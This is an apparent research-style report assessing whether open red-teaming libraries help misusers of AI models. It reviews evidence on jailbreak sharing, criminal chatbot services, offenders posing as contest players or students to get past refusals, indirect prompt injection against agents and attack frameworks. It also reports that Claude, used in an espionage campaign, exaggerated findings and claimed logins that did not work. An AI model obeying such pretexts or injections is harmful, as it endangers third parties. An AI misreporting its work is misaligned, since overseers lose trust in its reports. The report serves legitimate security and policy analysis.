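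That benefit may be small. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named as one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses too, a misuser loses little. The change still makes sense as a precaution if the technique might have led to a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed that companies judge a jailbreak's severity partly by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools.

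### From a good answer to a finished task

A model can find a software flaw almost by itself, but somebody who wants to make a virus also has to handle cells and laboratory equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with that physical work in a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

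Half of the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much a jailbreak that defeated those classifiers would have helped a beginner in 2025.

Of the 77 people with models, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have greatly reduced the success rate or made it more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

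Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group that had them, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). That group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, though the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit.

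Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The low completion rates are evidence that r is small for this kind of harm, especially since the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a misuser would have to find or build. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice, so more practised users might have done better. Models have also improved since 2025.

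Novices benefited much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which required programming. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That is close to the UK AI Security Institute's result for writing a laboratory protocol. The laboratory trial used models of about the same generation, so the contrast suggests that physical skills were a large part of the difficulty there, although the two studies set different tasks.

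Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and some of the questions may not have triggered a refusal. But if about nine in ten novices could get their answers without a jailbreak library, p₀ was about 0.9 for those questions, and a perfect library could have raised it by at most about ten percentage points.

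On many of the problems, models alone scored higher than novices who used them. For harm done entirely on a computer, a beginner may therefore do better by leaving more of the work to the model.

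## What misusers have been seen to use

Criminals choose their own tools, unlike volunteers in an experiment, who use the ones researchers give them. If jailbreak libraries helped criminals as much as exploit frameworks do, investigators might expect to catch some criminals using these libraries. But they have mostly reported offenders copying prompts from websites, lying about who they were, stealing accounts, or switching to a model that didn't refuse.

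### Where people shared jailbreaks in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. They searched 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. They relied mostly on the labels users had given their own posts, then checked a sample by hand.

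The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Just 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most productive of them shared 36 over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. But the 28 accounts averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, less than a fifth of the collection.

To see how long jailbreaks lasted, Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small cluster over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger cluster over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and rework the prompts that succeed. That is plausible, but a cluster with more prompts will tend to cover a longer period anyway, because it includes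 more posting dates. People may also have posted a prompt long after it stopped working.

Some old prompts still worked. Five of them got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Then OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, and about 71% of the prompts in the collection fell below a 10% success rate. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update therefore hurt people who could only copy and paste prompts much more than people who could reword them.

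Hobbyists were also packaging jailbreaks without help from security companies. Visitors to the website JailbreakChat voted on which prompts worked, which gave later visitors something like garak's ranking. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of newly shared jailbreaks appeared on websites. On one of these, FlowGPT, users combined a jailbreak with a model and published them as a finished chatbot. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms, where companies might notice it.

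Shen and colleagues did not learn what anyone did with the prompts. One popular family made the model swear in every sentence, which is more likely to entertain people than to help them commit fraud. The study is good evidence that a persistent beginner could find a working jailbreak in 2023, but it counts people who shared jailbreaks, an unknown number of whom meant no harm.

### Criminal services in 2023

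In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums for people selling language models to criminals. They found 25 such listings, which advertised 14 services. They also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar platform, Poe, that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. They identified the model behind seven of these from the service's code, hosting page or network traffic, or inferred it by comparing the service's answers with those of known models. For the other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, they report jailbreak prompts but no model.

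| Service | Price | How it avoided refusals |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT and MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens each | Jailbreak prompts |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Probably GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5, with no jailbreak identified |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Older OpenAI model that did not filter its answers |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Older OpenAI model that did not filter its answers |
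| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Probably an older OpenAI model that did not filter its answers |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Probably an altered version of the open-weight model Llama 2 |

Four of the nine therefore used jailbreaks, or probably did, and another four used models that would answer without one. Three of those last four, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, depended on models that ran on OpenAI's servers, and they stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. The fourth, FreedomGPT, used a model that anyone could download, and it was still running in March.

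The free chatbots relied much more heavily on jailbreaks. Of the 198, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, and only two ran on a model that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. Their creators do not seem to have needed original jailbreaks, since the prompts used much the same vocabulary as 744 that were already public. The prompt behind EscapeGPT, a paid service, also closely resembled a public one. Lin and colleagues found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services. Many customers were probably paying for convenience, or did not know that they could get something similar free.

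Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT, the best-known service, received $28,325 in less than two months of 2023. But when Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, the seller never gave them access, and other buyers complained on forums that the same had happened to them. The payments suggest that criminals wanted such a tool, but they are poor evidence that anybody used it.

The services that did work were not very capable. Lin and colleagues write that tools of this kind let people with limited technical skills produce complicated attacks, but their own tests give that claim little support. They asked the nine services for programs to exploit two flaws in a piece of web software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. On a training system full of deliberate weaknesses, seven of 39 programs succeeded. In a separate test, 83 volunteers recognised 78% of the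 services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. The volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, and they also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, so they would probably have caught fewer in their own inboxes. The comparison still suggests that in 2023 jailbroken chatbots wrote less convincing phishing emails than experienced fraudsters did.

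A seller could replace the model behind such a service with a current one in an afternoon, so these failures don't show what a similar service can do in 2026. The sellers' choice between jailbreaks and unrestricted models has changed less.

### How offenders got past refusals in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from companies that can see what people ask their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) was Google's first long account of attacks planned with Gemini, and one of its headings describes the jailbreak attempts as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reported only a "handful" of these attempts. In one, a state-backed hacking group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added simple coding requests. Gemini supplied a harmless conversion script, then refused when the group asked for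 the same code in another programming language. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, but none found a new way past its safeguards.

Attackers had more success lying about who they were or what they were doing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer it had already broken into. Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, in which players attack practice machines, and Gemini gave it useful advice. The group later used the same excuse for phishing and other attacks. An Iranian group that met refusals while developing malware pretended to be a student working on a final project or someone writing an academic article. The hackers behind the 2025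 espionage campaign run through Claude Code also posed as legitimate security testers.

A pretext like this takes one sentence and no technical skill, so a jailbreak library would have saved these groups little effort. It is also hard to block because, as Google Threat Intelligence Group points out, the same questions would have been innocent coming from a real contestant. A provider can train a model to recognise a famous jailbreak, but refusing everyone who claims to be a student would mostly block real students. Google closed the offenders' accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model, but did not say how often the same excuses now succeed.

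Pretexts do not always work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week. Gemini helped the group fix code and do research, but refused when it tried to build things that broke Google's rules.

Other attackers had no refusal to overcome, because their requests looked harmless. APT28, a Russian military hacking group, used malware that relied on an open-weight model to generate ordinary commands for listing a computer's hardware and copying documents into a folder. Only someone who knew where the commands would run could have seen the danger. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, used Gemini to generate short programs that also looked harmless out of context. For requests like these, p₀ is already close to 100%, so a jailbreak could barely raise it.

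By 2026, some groups were putting more visible effort into getting accounts than into wording prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists free GitHub programs that attackers used, or tried to use, to register accounts automatically and to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers can use such programs to replace banned accounts, which they cannot do with jailbreak libraries.

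The same researchers wrote in May that attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core safeguards of leading models. Google has an interest in that conclusion, and it seems to conflict with the researchers' own examples of hackers who adopted false identities to steer a model past its safeguards. Both can be true if the hackers mostly got answers to borderline questions, which a model should answer for one person and refuse for another.

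### Access and bypass tools sold together

The best-documented sale of jailbreak tools is the subject of a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024. It sued ten unnamed people over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The sale had nothing to do with hacking companies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the court unsealed the case in mid-January, and the misused features included the image generator DALL-E.

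According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 got into Microsoft customers' accounts using login credentials the customers had exposed in public sources. They altered what the AI services would do and resold the access, with detailed instructions for producing forbidden material. Buyers mostly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities.

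Within the network, creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold them at different prices, and users made the pictures. Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and a court order let it seize a website the network depended on. Members then began blaming one another. Microsoft's lawyers received one email claiming that a single relay for the stolen accounts had more than 3,500 users. Its author was trying to incriminate somebody else, and Microsoft does not confirm the number.

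Storm-2139 gave its customers roughly what Metasploit gives an unskilled attacker, a tool they could use without understanding it or the safeguards it defeated. The harm also had a high r, so the case is evidence that packaged jailbreaks can matter. But the customers were also buying the use of a stolen account, for which someone else paid the bill and risked the ban, and probe libraries don't supply stolen accounts. Microsoft describes the bypass tools as the network's own work and does not trace them to any open testing project.

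Sellers have offered similar packages for cyber attacks. The makers of one, Xanthorox, advertised it as a private model they had built to write malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, which its makers had linked together with four open-source programs. Google's researchers say that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on established ones. To use those models in bulk, criminals need API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. Thieves steal these keys from badly secured software and sell them in a thriving market.

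Other sellers rely partly on models that do not refuse. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, investigated Nytheon AI, a service on the anonymous Tor network whose customers could choose among many models. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) covers Cato's findings on two other products. One was a version of the open-weight model Mixtral, and the other passed customers' requests to xAI's Grok with instructions that stopped it from refusing. The article's headline gives a price of 60 euros a month.

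People who pay 60 euros a month presumably expect to save more than that in time and trouble, so the prices are some evidence that packaging jailbreaks adds value, even if jailbreaks are easy to find. Some criminals have also tried to hire people with the skill. Sophos' *AI in the underground* includes a forum post advertising for a specialist in writing prompts for OpenAI's models. However, none of these reports separates the value of the jailbreak from the value of the account, the anonymity or the convenience, and, as WormGPT's customers found, an advertised product may not exist.

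### From tutorial to product in three months

In a more recent case, one person quickly turned jailbreaks into something to sell. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. In March 2026, Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum and posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus, saying he wanted to earn the forum's trust. Maor dates the post to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March.

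Trim did not expect his methods to work every time. For requests that Claude still refused, he recommended three other models. As a last resort, readers could rent a server for about $3 an hour and run a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5 with its refusals removed. He also told them where to buy a Claude API key for $4. Jailbreaking the hosted model was therefore worth trying first, but if Claude refused, Trim lost only the difference in quality between Claude and the next model on the list. That difference is the quantity H × (1 − t) − A from the earlier formula, as someone in his position might estimate it.

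On 21 June he returned with a product, AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 examines the most serious ones, and GLM-5 writes the reports on how to exploit them. Fourteen conventional scanning programs do the rest of the work. Trim promised a full report on a website in less than ten minutes.

Maor names several of those scanners, including free programs that legitimate testers use every day. One of them, Nuclei, came with more than 3,000 templates for recognising weaknesses. Trim was evidently willing to use open security tools, and he took the ones that attack websites, but Maor mentions no jailbreak library among the parts. Trim probably had little use for one because he had his own methods, and his customers would not need one because he had already done the jailbreaking for them.

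Maor's account rests on what Trim wrote in the forum. Another member confirmed that the jailbreaks worked, but Maor does not report any test of the product, and the success rates come from Trim, who was selling it. Trim gave the first 50 testers free access and was still looking for business partners, so it isn't clear that anyone had paid him. Maor calls the story a blueprint that the criminal underground is starting to follow, but one seller is not enough evidence of a trend, and Cato has a commercial interest in the claim because its customers are companies that worry about such threats.

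Maor also attaches great importance to the system prompt of Claude Fable 5, the hidden instructions that the model receives before a user types anything, which Trim claimed to have adapted from a leaked copy. Someone who knows those instructions may find it easier to argue around them. But a leaked prompt does not switch off Fable 5's classifiers, and Trim's product ran on Opus 4.8. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that a user on another forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt one day after the model's release. ZeroFox, which monitors such forums, calls the jailbreaks it found there "alleged".

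### No reported use of garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo

The names garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo do not appear in Google's reports of February and May 2026, Microsoft's description of Storm-2139 or Maor's account of Trim.

Investigators name open tools when they recognise them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group that used two published AI programs for testing network security, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. It also found attackers experimenting with a free add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 past cases of software flaws. If probe libraries had been as prominent in these attacks, Google would probably have mentioned at least one.

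The strength of this absence as evidence depends on how likely a report would be to mention a library if misusers commonly used them. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that such use is common, then reads four reports that mention no library. If each report had only a 10% chance of mentioning one when use was common, all four would omit it about 66% of the time, and the reader's estimate should fall only to about 40%. If each had a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to about 6%. These figures are invented, and they treat the four reports as independent, although two come from the same team at Google and are not independent of each other.

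The true chance is probably low. A provider receives the text of a prompt, but not the name of the program that sent it. In one case from February, a Chinese group told Gemini that it was trying out Hexstrike, but most misusers reveal less. A provider could recognise some of garak's prompts, since anyone can read them, but thousands of them arriving together would look like a test run by one of garak's ordinary users. A misuser might also run a library once to find a jailbreak that works and then use only that jailbreak. The provider would later see a single prompt, which could also have come from a forum.

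Metasploit's users were easier for outsiders to study because their attacks had to reach someone else's machine, where decoys could record them. Evidence of a jailbreak stays with the provider, which decides what to publish. Providers tend to describe striking cases, such as espionage by a foreign state, and cases in which they stopped the attacker. They would be unlikely to describe someone who used a probe library to get help with an ordinary scam.

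If the offender uses another company's model or a private one, perhaps nobody will see the conversation. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a large attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google's researchers were confident that AI had helped to write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. They didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, and they could not say whether the model had refused at first or how the criminals had got it to cooperate.

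The largest gap in the evidence is private use of open-weight models, but it matters less here because people who run an altered model don't need a jailbreak library. The most important gap is misuse of hosted models with strong safeguards, where a library could help and only the provider can observe what users do. Criminal cases may eventually supply some of this evidence, because police who seize a suspect's computer can see which programs are installed.

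## Where open tools may matter more: AI agents

Most of the misusers described so far wanted something from a model's reply, such as an image, a program or advice. Agents can also take actions, so attackers can use prompt injection to turn someone else's agent against its owner, or run their own agent to break into computers. Open tools could help with either, but there is much better evidence that they have helped with break-ins than with prompt injection.

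### Attacking somebody else's agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. An attacker sends it an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent replies with a customer's details. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that such an attack may work without the user typing anything.

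Prompt injection resembles software exploitation much more closely than jailbreaking does, because the victim is a third party and the attacker gets data or an action instead of text. In the worked example's terms, r is high because little work may remain once the agent has sent the records. Someone who wants a phishing email can turn to a more permissive model, but no other model has access to this company's customers. The attacker's realistic alternatives are conventional, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in the company's software.

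An injection that works on one business's agent may also work on others, because many businesses build agents on the same few models and connect them to the same services. Similarly, an exploit can work on every server that runs the same program. Much of the repair is up to each business. The model's provider can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions, but the business decides which records the agent can open and whether a person has to approve a payment.

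As with jailbreaks, a provider's changes to a hosted model reach every agent at once, which is the main difference from installed software. Google makes such changes to Gemini in its office products, though Gavish doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem permanently.

Results also vary from one run to the next. A reliable exploit works nearly every time on a matching version of a program, but a hidden instruction may work on a model once and then fail ten times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker with one target will probably fail. But if 500 agents read the same web page, the chance that the instruction works on at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Unreliable injections are therefore more useful for attacking many agents across the internet than for attacking a chosen company.

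### The agent red-teaming competition

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents. Gray Swan AI, which runs public contests like this, held the competition with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

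An attack succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records or selling insulin above the legal price. The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody lost real data or money. Automated judges ruled on each attempt first, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

In a direct attack, the participant talked to the agent, much as in an ordinary jailbreak. In an indirect attack, the participant planted instructions in material the agent would read. The organisers call both prompt injection, but only the indirect attacks resemble the case of the company's email. The table shows the share of sessions in which the attack succeeded.

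| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a harmful objective | 7.0% | No data |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a forbidden action. The two kinds of attack covered different mixes of scenarios, which may explain some of the gap. Another plausible reason is that companies had spent more effort teaching models to refuse users than to distrust documents.

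Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model. The researchers also tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, which needed only a change of task, succeeded for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A template like this has much of the convenience of a Metasploit module, because its user doesn't have to understand why it works.

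The researchers then built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, keeping up to five of the best for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. They tried these attacks on 19 models. With a single attempt per behaviour, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases. With ten attempts, they succeeded against most models on nearly every behaviour. Participants had developed many of these attacks against the same models, which makes the result less surprising. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

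This is good evidence that a well-chosen collection of injections could help an unskilled attacker considerably. Someone who obtained the 4,700 attacks would have had the best results of a month's work by almost 2,000 people. They would still have had to adapt the attacks to the victim's agent, possibly without knowing its tools or instructions. Participants also saw at once whether an attempt had succeeded, while someone who plants text on a web page often can't tell. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these success rates are not a good guide to current agents.

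### Injections on live web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections already online. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches. About half the matches were harmless, such as tutorials that quoted an injection to explain it. The archive had 9,676 pages with a real injection, or about eight per million. The researchers found another 2,046 pages through two services that scan for machines connected to the internet.

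Few of these pages look like the work of criminals. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive, and only 1.8% came from visitors' comments. Across both sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template was just an instruction for the model to return random numbers. A publisher might hide such a line to stop a company from copying its articles, which is quite different from stealing customer records.

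The injections also had little effect. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a page containing an injection. The models obeyed it at most 8% of the time, a rate reached by smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An operator can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model, by changing how its software prepares web pages.

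These rates are far below the 27.1% that participants achieved with indirect attacks in the competition. Participants competed for prizes and could revise an attack until it succeeded, while a site owner may have copied a single line and never tested it. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that someone looking for a working injection would gain much more from a tested collection than from copying what is already on the web.

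Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026, after searching several monthly versions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It used Gemini to sort the matches and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. Some told an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. A small number aimed to steal data, and Google's example was a site owner's experiment.

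Google found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the starting number, so the increase may represent only a few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's findings and a study by the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, but only eight pages in a million contain them.

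The most clearly criminal example comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, the team reported a page advertising military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI ad checker approve the scam. The team also found pages meant to start unauthorised payments, and counted 22 techniques for delivering or disguising instructions.

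Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case of prompt injection working on a real advertisement checker. It rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which ones succeed. An instruction to empty a bank account therefore counts as severe even if every agent ignores it. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block these attacks.

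The web searches could easily have missed the most dangerous injections. Khodayari et al. and Google both started from known phrases, so they would have overlooked an attack in unusual wording. The archive they searched also leaves out private email and shared documents, which are better ways to reach a particular company. The searches are good evidence that public pages contain few effective injections, but very weak evidence about targeted attacks.

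### Confirmed thefts

Criminals have used prompt injection to steal credentials from AI companies. The most serious case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) involves GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies. The group placed malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, causing it to reveal the keys to the vendor's accounts with several model providers. The group then used those keys to run its next attacks at the vendor's expense.

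The group used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using similar methods with small changes for each. This is how one would expect criminals to use a transferable exploit. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from services that connect customers to models through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. These thefts caused losses, and stolen keys make an attack look like the victim's own activity. In another operation, with no reported prompt injection, criminals obtained a stolen key that supported attacks on other organisations for about three weeks.

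Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands and often have access to a developer's accounts. Anthropic mentions attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but does not identify any victims or losses. Other criminals had no use for an injection library because they tricked people into installing malware. They advertised cheap access to leading models, then persuaded customers to install login-stealing malware disguised as a coding agent, sometimes as Claude Code.

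Anthropic does not trace any of the thefts by prompt injection to a published collection. In 2025, security researchers published prompts for stealing data through agents, but by February 2026 Google had not seen attackers use these or other advanced methods in significant numbers on the public web. Google took this as a sign that attackers had not yet turned the research into something they could use at scale.

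On web pages, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Much of this repetition comes from individual operators putting the same line on every page, so it is weak evidence of a shared library. One template appeared on 1,463 pages that belonged to two hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, so people may have copied it from each other or installed the same software, but it contained only an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely.

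Published testing tools could still have helped the thieves prepare. Many providers sell access to the same models that their customers use in agents, so an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of an agent without leaving a trace at the victim's company. A probe library would save time in that rehearsal. The competition results make this a serious possibility, but no investigator has yet reported a case.

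### Frameworks that run attacks with a model

HexStrike AI and similar programs connect a language model to existing scanners and attack tools, so the model can make many of the choices that Metasploit leaves to its user. The user can state a goal in ordinary language, and the model selects the tools, reads their output and decides what to try next. Trim's website scanner combined models with conventional programs in much the same way.

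HexStrike AI became well known in early September 2025, a few days after the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in its NetScaler network equipment. According to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), people on criminal forums were trying to use the framework against such flaws within hours of its release. The security company also repeated their claim that HexStrike had cut the time needed for an attack from days to less than ten minutes. The Hacker News (2025) adds that some forum users claimed to have used HexStrike to break into NetScaler equipment and offered apparently vulnerable machines to others.

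All of this came from the forum users. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes the evidence as screenshots in which "alleged" attackers discussed the framework. People on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate, especially if they are selling access to machines. The framework's size is also uncertain. Check Point Research says it has more than 150 specialised AI agents, The Hacker News says dozens, and SC Media says more than a dozen.

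The claims became firmer as other organisations repeated them. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, states that HexStrike directly led to the exploitation of the flaws and to real breaches. Attackers did exploit the most serious of the three flaws, as Anvilogic, another security company, notes. But that flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were already using it before a patch existed, so these attacks are not evidence that anyone used HexStrike. The number of exposed machines also fell sharply from nearly 28,000 within a week, leaving later attackers with fewer targets.

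Google caught a suspected Chinese group using HexStrike against a Japanese company, which is better evidence than claims in a forum. This shows that attackers have used the framework, but not that it made them faster or let them do something new.

CyberStrikeAI, a free framework by a developer in China, has more than 100 security tools and an AI component that decides how to apply them. Early in 2026, a suspected Russian-speaking attacker using Claude and DeepSeek compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries, by Amazon's count. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, then linked CyberStrikeAI to a server the attacker had used to search for vulnerable devices.

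According to ProArch's *AI‑Assisted FortiGate Breach*, Team Cymru based its finding on a server that identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI and on traffic logs that showed the server communicating with FortiGate devices. These records place the framework on a machine used in the campaign, but they don't establish which of the 600 break-ins it carried out, if any. The Hacker News nevertheless states that the attacker used it to execute the attacks. ProArch says that even minimally skilled people can run large campaigns with it, but traffic logs contain no information about anyone's skill.

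Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* connects only one of them to the breached firewalls. The other 20 may have belonged to criminals or to security testers trying the program, since both would have left the same trace.

Some of the strongest evidence that criminals use public frameworks comes from Anthropic, which can examine how people use Claude. It found that GTG-50020, the group behind the theft from the AI vendor, used frameworks such as PentAGI, a free program similar to HexStrike. So did a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

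Those 14 break-ins don't measure PentAGI's contribution, because the hacktivist also used Claude to write several original tools, including an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the popular program for building websites. An amateur with only a public framework might have achieved far less. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for publication, so we can't use them to estimate how often people who download such frameworks succeed.

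### The espionage campaign of 2025

The campaign that made this style of attack famous used a private framework. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports only a handful of confirmed intrusions.

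Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than a person could type them.

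These figures measure how the group divided the work, not how much more it achieved than it would have without Claude. A well-funded espionage service could probably have broken into some of the same organisations with more staff. For this group, much of the benefit may have been lower costs and more simultaneous attacks. A less experienced group with the same system might have gained more, but it would have had more trouble checking the results. Claude often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes presented public information as a discovery or claimed to have logins that did not work.

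The group used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic writes that the group's own programming focused on connecting these tools to Claude and tracking progress across many attacks. The public frameworks do the same. Less than a year later, Anthropic warned that programs such as PentAGI gave anyone who downloaded them much of the same structure.

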